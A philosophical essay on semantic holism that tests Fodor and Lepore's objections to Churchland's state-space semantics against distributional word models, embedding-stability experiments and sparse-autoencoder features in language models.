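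Artificial neural networks develop such spaces as they learn. Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, describes a network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell trained to recognize faces. After training, the patterns for women's and men's faces lay in different regions of the space. Cottrell then gave the network a photograph of a woman with a fifth of her face covered. The network still identified her, and its middle layer produced a pattern for a whole face, with eyes roughly like hers. Churchland thinks that the space contains general knowledge about faces, and that this knowledge is part of what gives each concept its content.

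Churchland's spaces come from perception and distributional models come from text, but in both, closeness in the space represents similarity of meaning. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued that Churchland had not found a way to measure similarity of meaning, and that such similarity would be of little use even if he had.

### Four jobs for a theory of meaning

A theory of meaning should specify when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and a traditional theory gets this result by pairing "Nixon" with the man and "is dead" with the property of being dead. Fodor and Lepore suppose that a theory based on similarity would pair "is dead" with a range of properties similar to being dead. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so the theory could count "Nixon is dead" as true while Nixon was still alive. Settling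 for rough truth doesn't solve the problem, because a dog resembles a cat in many ways, yet "Dogs are cats" is not even roughly true.

A holist doesn't have to accept this picture. Ann's "dead" could pick out one exact property and Ben's a different but very similar one. Each of their sentences would then have exact truth conditions, and similarity would matter only when someone compares the two speakers. But if Ben's "dead" covers deep comas and Ann's doesn't, "He is dead" could be true when Ben says it and false when Ann says it about the same patient. The holist also still needs an account of reference, because a word's position in a space doesn't determine which property it picks out.

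A theory of meaning also has to explain how the meanings of words combine. Fodor and Lepore hold that this requires a word to contribute the same meaning wherever it occurs, as "brown" does in "brown dog" and "brown cat". They argue that similarity of meaning is too weak for this. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "The leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. "Leopard" is similar in meaning to "explosion" in "The explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But no part of the explosion sentence is similar in meaning to "cat".

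The example shows that similarity doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. It doesn't show that similarity breaks down when words combine, because the leopard sentence is not part of the explosion sentence. Vectors give a better idea of what would happen. Suppose, crudely, that the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its words. Let Ann's vectors for "pet" and "fish" be p and f, and Ben's be p′ and f′. Then

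|(p + f) − (p′ + f′)| ≤ |p − p′| + |f − f′|

If the vector for a phrase is the sum of its words' vectors, the gap between Ann's and Ben's vectors for "pet fish" is at most the sum of their gaps for "pet" and "fish", so if they are close on the words, they will be fairly close on the phrase. The gaps can add up in a long sentence, and other ways of combining vectors can enlarge them. A theory of similar meanings can therefore explain composition, but it loses precision that a theory of identical meanings keeps.

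Fodor and Lepore argue that their doubts about composition also apply to translation, even though a good translation often preserves meaning only roughly. A language has an unlimited number of sentences, so a finite translation manual must list corresponding words and give rules for composing everything else from them. The doubts have some force here. "Dead" and "comatose" are fairly similar in meaning, but if someone translated "Only the dead may be buried" using a word for the comatose, the resulting law would not be fairly similar to the original.

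Finally, a theory of meaning should help explain what people do. If Ann wants something and believes she won't get it unless she takes a certain action, she will usually try to take that action. This explanation works only if what she wants is what her belief is about. Imitation diamonds are made to be similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond has no reason to go to a shop that sells imitations. A landscape with a tiger in it can be very similar to one without. Fodor and Lepore conclude that things that are only similar are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal.

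This is a good objection to using similarity inside one person's reasoning, but holists can rely on identity there instead. At a given moment, Ann's desire and her belief can both contain her own concept of a diamond, and Ben's can both contain his. The general pattern then fits both people, because it doesn't require their concepts to match. Holists do lose exact generalizations about particular things, such as the one about thirsty people and water. These would hold only for people whose concepts of water are similar enough in the right respects.

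Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to answer that his theory was too radical to judge by whether it solved the old problems. They called this answer "a pig in a poke" because nobody had specified which new problems the theory would solve instead.

### What the dimensions stand for

Even if similarity were useful, whether a space measured it correctly would depend on the space's dimensions. If we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, nearness in the face space will no longer predict which faces look alike. Fodor and Lepore therefore think vectors are less novel than Churchland believed. The old theory that a concept is a bundle of features amounts to a space in which every dimension has only two values, and psychologists had been building semantic spaces with continuous dimensions for decades.

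The geometry doesn't determine which dimensions to use. One can place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or place red in a space of fruits, since a typical red is the red of apples. A space represents how similar its concepts are to one another, but not how similar its dimensions are, so it captures fewer relations of meaning as more concepts serve as dimensions. If every concept had its own dimension, we would learn from the theory only that apples score highly for being apples.

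Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland was quietly assuming that all the dimensions are sensory. This would settle which dimensions to use, but it would also revive the empiricist doctrine that all concepts come from the senses, which they thought deeply implausible. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, Prinz (2012) argues that the doctrine is more workable than it looks and might allow Churchland's theory to survive. But he thinks empiricism raises further problems for the theory, and that Churchland had answered only some of the objections.

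The dimensions also need contents of their own. Giving rocks a high position on a dimension of hardness in effect makes the inference from "is a rock" to "is hard" part of what "rock" means, so "hard" can't then get its meaning from its relation to "rock". If "hard" gets its meaning from its position in a further space, the dimensions of that space need contents too. Churchland could say that the hardness dimension gets its content from a causal connection with hard things. But then a causal connection could presumably also give "dog" its content, and positions in the space would no longer be needed to explain meaning.

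Churchland replies that no simple causal connection could link a concept to something like a sock. The effects of socks on the senses vary with circumstances and are hard to tell apart from those of slippers, mittens, tea cosies and hand puppets. Children learn to pick out socks only by learning a lot about what socks are like and how they differ from other things. This seems right as an account of how people recognize socks, but an atomist can say that such knowledge keeps the connection working without being part of what "sock" means, much as a telescope connects an astronomer with a star without being part of what the star's name means.

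Fodor and Lepore's remaining question is how to compare two spaces with different dimensions. Suppose Ann thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ann's space then has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara, and Ben's doesn't. According to Fodor and Lepore, similarity is defined only for concepts with positions on the same dimensions, so Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar Ann's and Ben's concepts of Nebraska are. People can also give the same dimensions different weights. Two people might both judge philosophers and engineers partly by how well read they are, but disagree about which profession has the greater need to be well read.

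Fodor and Lepore argue that when one person's space is part of another's, agreement on the shared dimensions doesn't make their concepts similar. Suppose Ben's space has only three dimensions, from hard to soft, from black to white and from heavy to light. Ann has the same three and puts rocks in the same place on each as Ben does, but she also has a dimension for how animate things are, and she thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore see the same difficulty in real cases. Homer knew that water is wet and drinkable and that it freezes in winter, but it is unclear how similar that makes his concept of water to ours.

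### Comparing distances instead

In 1992 Fodor and Lepore argued that two spaces can be the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing distances. They measure the distance between every pair of points in one network, do the same for the corresponding points in another, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in the two lists vary exactly in step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to vary together. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space does not change the correlation.

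This method also works for Ann's animate rocks. Suppose rocks and bricks are 1 unit apart in Ben's space, and Ann agrees with him on his three dimensions but adds a dimension for animacy, on which she places rocks 8 units above bricks. Their distance in her space is √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1. Comparing distances therefore reveals a large difference between Ann and Ben, as Fodor and Lepore think it should. Their example refutes the idea that Ben's concepts must be among Ann's if his dimensions are among hers, but it isn't an objection to comparing all the distances.

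To try out the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four different encodings, which they compared to the senses of different species:

| Encoding | What the network received for each sample |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings of light at different wavelengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same readings as 96 zeros and ones |
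| Gaussian | The same readings, each spread over five units |
| Sequential | Only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour |

They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random connections. Each network had a hidden layer of three units between its input and its output, so each sample became a point in a three-dimensional space. Networks trained on the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between those three and the sequential encoding.

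In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the real and sequential encodings, both slightly altered. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks trained on the same encoding correlated strongly, at 0.934 on average, although they had anywhere from three to ten dimensions. Networks trained on different encodings had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

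These results show that one can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions and that the number may matter little. They are weaker evidence that creatures with different senses would develop the same space. The real and Gaussian encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. The one substantially different encoding produced the low figure of 0.3. Every network also learned the same five colour labels, so some of the agreement probably reflects this shared training. Townsend (2023) later extended the method to compare networks with widely varying settings, and used it to evaluate Churchland's theory and similar ones.

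### Brain states or contents?

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that it addressed a different question. The dimensions of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are the activity levels of units that stand for neurons, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. Finding similar brain states in creatures with different numbers of neurons doesn't show that the creatures have similar thoughts. That would require an argument that similar states have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore thought that Churchland had confused the two kinds of similarity, and had explained something more like how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers.

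They doubted that the method worked even for brain states. A pattern of activity that makes a small-brained animal flee might not do so if the same neurons were part of a larger brain, because a pattern's effect depends on what else its neurons connect to.

Churchland says he is comparing arrangements of points, not brain states. Two systems could differ in every connection, contain different numbers of neurons or not be brains at all, and still have the same arrangement. The arrangement is abstract, as one would expect a concept to be. But many abstract similarities have nothing to do with meaning, so Churchland also needs his theory that a concept's content is the way it portrays some part of the world.

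Another problem was that Laakso and Cottrell had to match the points in one network to those in the other, and they did so using the colour sample that had produced each point. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looks like cheating if meaning is supposed to depend only on relations inside the system. Churchland conceded the problem and described a way to pair the points without labels.

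In his example, two networks have each learned to tell four families apart by their faces. Each network has one typical point for each family, and the four points form an irregular solid with four corners. Lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, trying both directions. Turn one solid around that edge until the corners meet, and repeat the process with its mirror image. If the solids have the same shape and no symmetry, all the corners will coincide in only one position, which shows how to pair the points. If the shapes differ slightly, choose the position with the best fit. Then compare each edge, of length *d*, with its partner, of length *d*′:

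similarity = 1 − average of |*d* − *d*′| / (*d* + *d*′)

A symmetrical solid can fit in more than one way. Churchland compares it to a drawing of a bearded man that looks the same upside down because the hair and the beard change places. He thinks such cases would be rare in trained networks.

The procedure removes the need for labels, but it doesn't show that concepts have the same content when their shapes match. Four families and four makes of car might happen to form solids of the same shape. By Churchland's test, the concept of one of the families would then have the same content as the concept of one of the makes. Such coincidences become less likely as the number of points grows, and researchers have since tried to pair much larger sets of concepts using only the relations among them. Churchland could also accept the result, since he holds that a concept with content doesn't automatically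 refer to anything. Fodor and Lepore treat reference as basic, so they would regard the result as a refutation.

Labels don't determine what a match means either. Suppose every red sample in a test is glossy and every blue sample is matt. A network that responds to colour could then have the same pattern of distances as one that responds to gloss. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead researchers about how the systems work. This supports Fodor and Lepore's complaint that similar patterns of activity don't guarantee similar contents.

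### Dimensions without meanings

Distributional models avoid some of these difficulties because they do not need meaningful dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues point out that Fodor and Lepore were thinking of dimensions like blueness and height. In a count model, the "paws" dimension records only a fact about the text, which a program can collect without any information about what "paws" means. Compressed and trained dimensions are even harder to interpret, though researchers have found some features they can interpret inside trained models.

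If the dimensions have no meanings, nobody has to explain where their meanings come from, so there is no regress. The puzzle about apples and red also disappears, because a full table of counts has a row and a column for each word. Its builder doesn't have to decide whether to define "apple" in terms of "red" or the reverse.

The number of dimensions still matters. Compressing the toy table from three dimensions to two raised the cosine of "dog" and "cat" from 0.61 to 0.96. A circle needs two dimensions, and a third adds nothing. Similarly, the shape of the cloud of points for a vocabulary needs a certain number of dimensions. A model with fewer loses some of the structure, and any extra dimensions are redundant. Grindrod and colleagues treat the number as a parameter to set by experiment. Builders can look for a good number by testing models on tasks such as judging whether two sentences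 have similar meanings.

This answer is sensible for someone who uses a model to measure meanings that something else has fixed. It is less satisfying on the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis. The tests score models against people's judgements, so people's existing grasp of meaning helps decide which space is right. If distribution fixes meaning by itself, the text should contain some reason to prefer 0.61 to 0.96, or the reverse.

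For comparisons between spaces, Grindrod and colleagues adopt the differential view, on which a word's meaning in a model lies in its distances from other words and not in its coordinates. The main argument for this view is that one can rotate the whole space, and so change almost every coordinate, without changing any cosine. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. For any vectors a and b,

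(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb = a · b

|Ra|² = (Ra) · (Ra) = a · a = |a|²

The cosine depends only on a · b and the two lengths, so it stays the same. The compressed toy vectors for "dog" and "cat" illustrate this. Turning the space by about 37 degrees replaces each pair of coordinates (*x*, *y*) with (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*):

| | "dog" | "cat" | Cosine | Straight-line distance | City-block distance |
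|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (91, −2) | (34, −11) | 0.96 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| After | (74, 53) | (33.8, 11.6) | 0.96 | 57.7 | 81.6 |

The new coordinates look nothing like the old ones, but the relation between the words is the same. So if the cosines carry all the meaning, no single dimension can have a meaning that matters. Rotation does change the city-block distance in the last column, which adds up the differences along each dimension. It rises from 66 to 81.6, although Grindrod and colleagues state that rotation preserves this distance too. Defenders of the differential view therefore have to choose a measure, such as the cosine, that doesn't depend on where the axes lie.

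They can also do without a space. Grindrod and colleagues mention the philosopher Mary Hesse's network model of meaning. The counts in a corpus can form a network in which each word is a point and lines join words that occur near each other, with heavier lines between words that occur together more often. Such a network contains the same information as the table and has no dimensions.

On the differential view, we can compare a word across spaces with different dimensions by looking at its neighbours in each. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both spaces represent it similarly. Even if Ben's corpus never mentions Guadalajara, we can check whether "Nebraska" is close to "Kansas" and "Iowa" in both his space and Ann's. So for these models, similarity can be defined across spaces with different dimensions.

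Researchers already make such comparisons to study how words change. In work that Grindrod and colleagues describe, Hamilton and colleagues built spaces from texts of different periods and rotated them to line up as closely as possible. They then checked the result against known changes in meaning. For example, "awful" once meant something like "awe-inspiring".

This comparison avoids the circularity Fodor objects to, at least as a way to compare the roles of words, because it uses distances within each person's space and doesn't assume that the two people share any belief. Finding "Kansas" on both lists shows that Ann and Ben have a neighbour with the same spelling, but not that they mean the same by it. However, the spelling only suggests which words to pair, and the rest of the pattern can show that the suggestion is wrong. If Ben had learned "cat" and "dog" the wrong way round, pairing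 his words with Ann's by spelling would give a poor match, and swapping those two would improve it.

So the differential view answers much of Fodor and Lepore's attack on dimensions, but it does little about the four jobs. A cosine between "dead" and "comatose", however precise, doesn't determine whether "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is in a coma. A two-factor theorist can use reference to explain truth and use distances only to compare roles. Someone who thinks meaning consists only of distances can't do this. They don't have to explain what gives each dimension its content, but they do have to explain how the whole arrangement comes to be about dogs, cats and birds.

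### How similar is similar enough?

Even when comparing roles, a holist needs some idea of how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest two answers. One is that success comes in degrees. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike. What you and I meant by "peas" always differed slightly, and we call the exchange a failure only because the difference led you to serve food I dislike.

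They also answer that there may be a threshold, which researchers could find by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. They take the idea from the philosopher John Haugeland, who proposed testing whether a strange object plays chess by letting sceptics play against it. They add evidence from their own models that the neighbours of common words change little when the corpus grows.

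The dinner shows why a single similarity score may not be enough. The two people agree about nearly everything to do with peas, so their overall similarity should be high, yet one narrow difference caused the trouble. Conversely, a native of Omaha and a stranger to it may have very different beliefs about the city and still understand "The flight to Omaha is late" in the same way. Fodor and Lepore's point that similarity is always similarity in some respect therefore still applies when distances replace meaningful dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests combining similarity with context, so that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation count. This would help with the flight, but with the peas, someone would have to know before dinner that the variety was relevant.

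Measures of similarity can also give conflicting results. Suppose the distances between red and yellow, yellow and green, and red and green are 3, 5 and 6 in one network, and 6, 5 and 3 in another. With the colours paired by name, Churchland's formula gives a similarity of 0.78, which sounds high. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is −0.93, because the longest and shortest distances have changed places. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a field with a surplus of competing measures, where researchers are still asking what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

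Watching conversations could help to choose among the measures, since a good measure should predict when people misunderstand each other. But it wouldn't show that communication works because words have similar roles for both speakers. The misunderstanding over dinner was about which vegetables the word "peas" covered. If two people use a word for the same things, they may understand each other well despite having very different associations with it, as an atomist would expect.

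## Building and inspecting models: how far word relations shift, and whether dimensions have meanings

If the instability objection applies to distributional models, a few pages of new text should shift meanings across the whole vocabulary. Languages don't seem to change like that. In Grindrod's example, the arrival of "Brexit" around 2014 may have changed what "Europe" means, but it doesn't seem to have affected "kettle". To see whether models change as languages do, Grindrod and colleagues built models from one body of text, added another, and checked which words had new neighbours.

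### Adding a café to a long novel

The first model was built from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but has only 5,317 different words. *The Great Gatsby* has more different words in less than a tenth of the length. Because Stein repeats words so often, the program has many examples of most of them. For each word, it counted the words within ten places on either side. The most frequent words near "know" were "I", "to" and "it", which is uninformative because they are common near every word. Comparing each word's whole row of counts by cosine works better. By this measure, "understand" is closest to "know", at 0.952, and "see", "think" and "feel" score only slightly lower.

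Grindrod and colleagues then added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words set in a café, which lengthened the corpus by about 0.3%. The nine nearest neighbours of "know", which Stein uses 1,405 times and Hemingway three times, stayed the same and in the same order. All nine of the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed. Stein uses the word only twice, and in the original model it was close to "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Hemingway uses it five times, mostly for something to drink from, and "saucer", "waiter" and "table" moved to the top of its list of neighbours.

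The story also added new words, such as "nada", which occurs 21 times in Hemingway and never in Stein. The enlarged model still gives "nada" a cosine of 0.17 with "Hersland", a family name that occurs only in Stein. The two words are related through the vocabulary the texts share, since 318 of Hemingway's 412 different words also occur in the novel.

Grindrod and colleagues think the change to "glass" makes sense, since the enlarged corpus is like a language in which the word usually means a drinking glass. "Saucer" and "waiter" fit this explanation well, but the new list also includes "leaves", "sun", "wind", "rain", "ground" and "autumn", which have little to do with drinking. With ten places counted on each side, two uses of a word supply at most 40 neighbouring words, and seven supply at most 140. With so little text, the list depends heavily on which sentences the word occurs in. The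 experiment therefore supports their explanation less strongly than it supports the claim that a word's neighbourhood can change completely while that of "know" stays the same.

### Adding an encyclopedia of philosophy

For a larger test, they trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words. They then trained it on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million words, or 15%. "Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia. The lists below show the nearest five words from both experiments:

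| Word | Added text | Nearest before | Nearest after | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | Hemingway | understand, it, see, think, feel | understand, it, see, think, feel | 9 of 9 |
| "glass" | Hemingway | chandeliers, prisms, brocade, couches, paintings | saucer, waiter, table, leaves, sun | 0 of 9 |
| "can" | Encyclopedia | could, must, will, should, might | could, must, will, should, might | 10 of 10 |
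| "atomism" | Encyclopedia | hermeneutics, Marxian, literalism, teleological, structuralist | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical, Aristotelian, common-sense | 7 of 10 |

The only change in the list for "can" was that the last two words, "tend" and "allows", swapped places. "Atomism" kept seven of its ten neighbours even though its uses in the training data had increased more than seventyfold. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that the surrounding vocabulary kept its position stable. Wikipedia may have little about atomism, but it has plenty about the words near "atomism", and once the positions of those words are stable, a rare word's position can shift less.

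The list may also have been stable because its words weren't very specific to atomism. "Teleological" and "dialectic" could turn up in almost any abstract philosophical writing, and neither list includes "holism". A model could place "atomism" among philosophical terms both times without capturing much about atomism in particular.

Another difficulty is that word2vec starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different results. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this but report only one model for each corpus, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encyclopedia from that of different starting numbers.

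### Coordinates, distances and lists

Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability in a model. Absolute instability is variation in the words' coordinates, and differential instability is variation in their distances from one another. Absolute instability is severe in neural models. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* points out that training starts from random values, so each run gives every word a different vector. On the differential view, this doesn't affect meaning, because meaning depends on the distances between words rather than their coordinates.

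But the Stein experiment also produced differential instability. The cosine between "know" and "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and the cosine between "know" and "it" fell from 0.94286 to 0.94282. The other seven cosines in the list changed too, although the order of the neighbours stayed the same. Grindrod and colleagues treat these shifts as changes in absolute position, but a cosine is a relation between two words. If the meaning of "know" consists in its exact distances from other words, Hemingway's story changed that meaning, as critics of holism would predict.

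A holist can accept this. Grindrod and colleagues cite Mary Hesse, who held that using a word in a new situation shifts the meaning of every other word, "however little". The philosopher Richard Rorty compared such shifts to the gravitational pull of tiny, distant particles, which physicists ignore. The experiments show how small some of the changes are, which supports the reply that meanings stay similar as a language grows, though it doesn't show that they stay identical.

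### Different samples of the same language

In both experiments, the larger corpus contained all of the smaller one. Two speakers like Ann and Ben are in a different position, because each has read and heard things that the other hasn't. Antoniak and Mimno, in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, ran a test in 2018 that comes closer to this. They applied four methods of building vectors to six collections of text, including American court opinions, newspaper articles and posts from the website Reddit. In one version of the test, they repeatedly drew a random sample of *N* documents from a collection of *N*, putting each document back after drawing it. Some documents therefore appeared several times and others not at all. The chance that a sample misses a given document is

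(1 − 1/*N*)^*N* ≈ 0.37

so any two samples overlapped a good deal but were far from identical.

The neighbours of "pregnancy" in the opinions of one appeals court varied greatly from run to run. They included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus" in one run, "incarceration", "visit" and "arrival" in another, and "stepfather", "throat" and "jaw" in a third. No word appeared in all seven of the lists that Antoniak and Mimno print, and some pairs of lists had no word in common. The neighbours of "evolution" in posts from a science forum varied less. "Selection" came first every time, although "human" and "humans" ranked high in one run and were missing from another.

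The court collection has 9,729 opinions with an average of 2,108 words, or about 20 million words in all, nearly as long as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The length of the documents was part of the problem, because a word can be frequent in one long opinion and rare everywhere else, so its neighbours depend on whether the sample includes that opinion. Antoniak and Mimno found that variation increased with longer documents and smaller collections. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) also cites earlier work in which words were more stable within one subject area than across several.

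If speakers are like these models, Ann and Ben should agree closely about words they have both met often in similar settings, and less about rare words or words from each other's professions, which seems realistic. But given the results for "pregnancy", the stability of "know" and "can" doesn't show that word relations are stable in general.

Antoniak and Mimno got reliable results by averaging over many samples. This solves the problem for someone studying how a court uses language, and it would also suit a holist who thinks meaning belongs to a community. It is less useful to a holist like Block, who wants meanings to explain individual behaviour, because each person has only one history of reading and listening.

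### Telling change from noise

Grindrod and colleagues argue that some instability is desirable, because a model that never changed couldn't detect changes in meaning. Their main example is Hamilton and colleagues' study, which tracked words such as "awful" through texts from different periods. "Wanting" once usually meant "lacking", and "starting" once suggested a sudden movement, as when someone starts at a noise.

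Their method for lining up the spaces of two periods, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation or reflection R that makes this sum as small as possible:

|Ra₁ − b₁|² + |Ra₂ − b₂|² + … + |Raₙ − bₙ|²

Here a₁ and b₁ are the vectors for one word in the earlier and later periods, a₂ and b₂ are those for another word, and so on. Because the rotation R preserves the distances between words within each period, it removes absolute instability and leaves only differential instability. If the two vectors for "awful" still differ after the rotation, the word's relations to other words have changed.

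A change in a word's neighbours between decades may still be noise. Two samples of court opinions from the same five years gave "pregnancy" quite different neighbours, so a difference between decades is informative only if it is larger than the difference between two samples from one decade. We know from other sources that "awful" changed its meaning, which provides an independent check, but a historian looking for unknown changes would have to resample the texts to measure this variation.

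### What shared spelling leaves out

All these comparisons match words by their spelling. The program treats Stein's "know" and Hemingway's "know" as the same word before it counts anything. Hamilton and colleagues likewise had to assume that "awful" in one period corresponds to "awful" in another. The experiments therefore don't show whether relations alone could reveal which words correspond. Other researchers have studied that harder problem.

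These results also don't show how much similarity communication requires. In reply to this objection, Grindrod and colleagues suggest that success may come in degrees, or may have a threshold that misunderstandings would reveal. Either way, they need a measure of similarity that goes down when communication goes wrong, and neighbour lists may not provide one. Suppose a group of people has learned "left" and "right" the wrong way round. The two words occur in very similar contexts, so each would probably have much the same neighbours in this group's writing as in everyone else's. But an outsider who followed the group's directions would go the wrong way.

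Antoniak and Mimno say there is no clear criterion for how much variation is acceptable. The experiments measure changes of 0.0005 in a cosine or of three words in a list of ten, but only evidence about actual conversations could show whether changes that size matter.

### Directions that people can read

Grindrod and colleagues avoided Fodor and Lepore's question about where dimensions get their contents by arguing that the dimensions of these models have no meanings. But researchers have found plenty inside language models that seems meaningful. An early discovery was that some differences between word vectors are nearly parallel:

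king − man + woman ≈ queen

The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction in the space corresponds to gender. In a model that Grindrod and colleagues built from twentieth-century novels, "shirt" − "arms" + "legs" gave "trousers", and "coffee" − "gray" + "grey" gave "tea", presumably because "gray" is the American spelling and "grey" the British one.

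A direction of this kind is compatible with the differential view. For any rotation R, Ra − Rb = R(a − b), so the direction rotates with the words. A map drawn only from the distances between towns will probably still have a direction in which the towns get colder. Similarly, a gender direction can be a pattern in the relations between words without being one of the dimensions that define the space.

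Sparse autoencoders allow researchers to find such directions in very large numbers. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, adopted them because single neurons often seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes a pattern of activity x from the language model and converts it into a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the pattern as

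x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

where each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned. Training reduces

|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the pattern. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that pushes most of the numbers to zero, so that only a few directions, called features, contribute to each pattern. Researchers, or another language model, label a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature in Claude responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers pushed the model's activity far in that direction, its output was only about the bridge and included claims to be the bridge.

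### Are features the parts of word meanings?

If a model contains millions of readable features, perhaps the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, rather than its distance from "queen" and "prince". *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) calls this the feature composition view. It would also explain how transformers handle context. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network could remove *ferocious* from the vector for "lion" and add *cuddly*. The view doesn't have to be holist, since "bachelor" could contain the feature *man* while "breakfast" has no connection with it.

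An autoencoder rebuilds each pattern of activity by adding features together, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that these features need not be parts of a meaning. Suppose every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Some columns will be identical, and one could use them to rebuild many different words. But the columns are parts of the printed shapes, not of the words' meanings.

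Fodor defended a theory of this sort with Jerrold Katz in 1963 and later rejected it. One of his objections was that few words apart from "bachelor" and "vixen" have successful definitions. Features may help with this because they come in degrees, whereas a traditional definition either includes an element or doesn't. But degrees strengthen another of Fodor's objections. If "red" means *colour* plus something else, that something else should also be a possible meaning. Yet anything that distinguishes red from the other colours seems to imply being a colour. Features also raise the question of what it would mean to have half as much of *royal*.

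Grindrod's stronger evidence comes from the features themselves. In the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". An autoencoder trained on a small language model found four features with a noticeable effect on "growing":

| What the feature responds to | Activation, as % of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of the word "grow" | 45 |
| First-person words and the passage of time | 15 |
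| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 |
| Verbs involving parts of the body | 8 |

These features fit the passage well, but the strongest one is for "grow" itself, so they don't analyse the word's meaning into anything simpler. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy. A random sample from a larger model includes features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries and a keyword used in computer code.

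Larger autoencoders don't solve the problem. They can have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words, so nothing forces them to learn a small set of basic meanings. The penalty for activating features can even favor compound meanings over basic ones. To represent a blue square, a small autoencoder might use *blue* and *square*. A larger one can activate fewer features by learning *blue square* as a single feature, with separate features for red squares and blue circles. For the same reason, an autoencoder may learn one feature for *Lily* and another for *women's names other than Lily*, instead of a general feature for women's names.

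Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items on a par with words. Related features lie near each other, so a holist can add them to the network of words. But features are directions, and there are infinitely many directions between any two, so the network would seem to have infinitely many points, which is hard to make sense of. Grindrod replies that not every direction has a meaning. The features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together in one model, but we shouldn't expect a third meaningful feature exactly halfway between them.

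Grindrod makes a good case against treating current features as the parts of word meanings. The proposal to add them to the network is weaker, because someone has to decide which ones to add. A small autoencoder has separate features for *blue* and *square*, while a large one has a feature for *blue square*. Leask and colleagues, whom Grindrod cites cautiously because they studied only two autoencoders, argue that no set of features is privileged. If they are right, Fodor and Lepore's problem of choosing the dimensions also applies to choosing the points in the network.

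### Single neurons

The rotation argument works for the word vectors in word2vec, but not for all the numbers in a transformer. Between its self-attention steps, a transformer passes each word's vector through a layer of neurons, and each neuron applies a fixed rule to a single number. If two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, and the rule replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs are (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees first, they become about (1.41, 0). The rule leaves these unchanged, and rotating them back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the axes changes the result. Real models use more complicated rules, but rotation changes their results too.

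A neuron is therefore an axis that affects what the network does. If individual neurons represent single concepts, some dimensions in language models have something like meanings.

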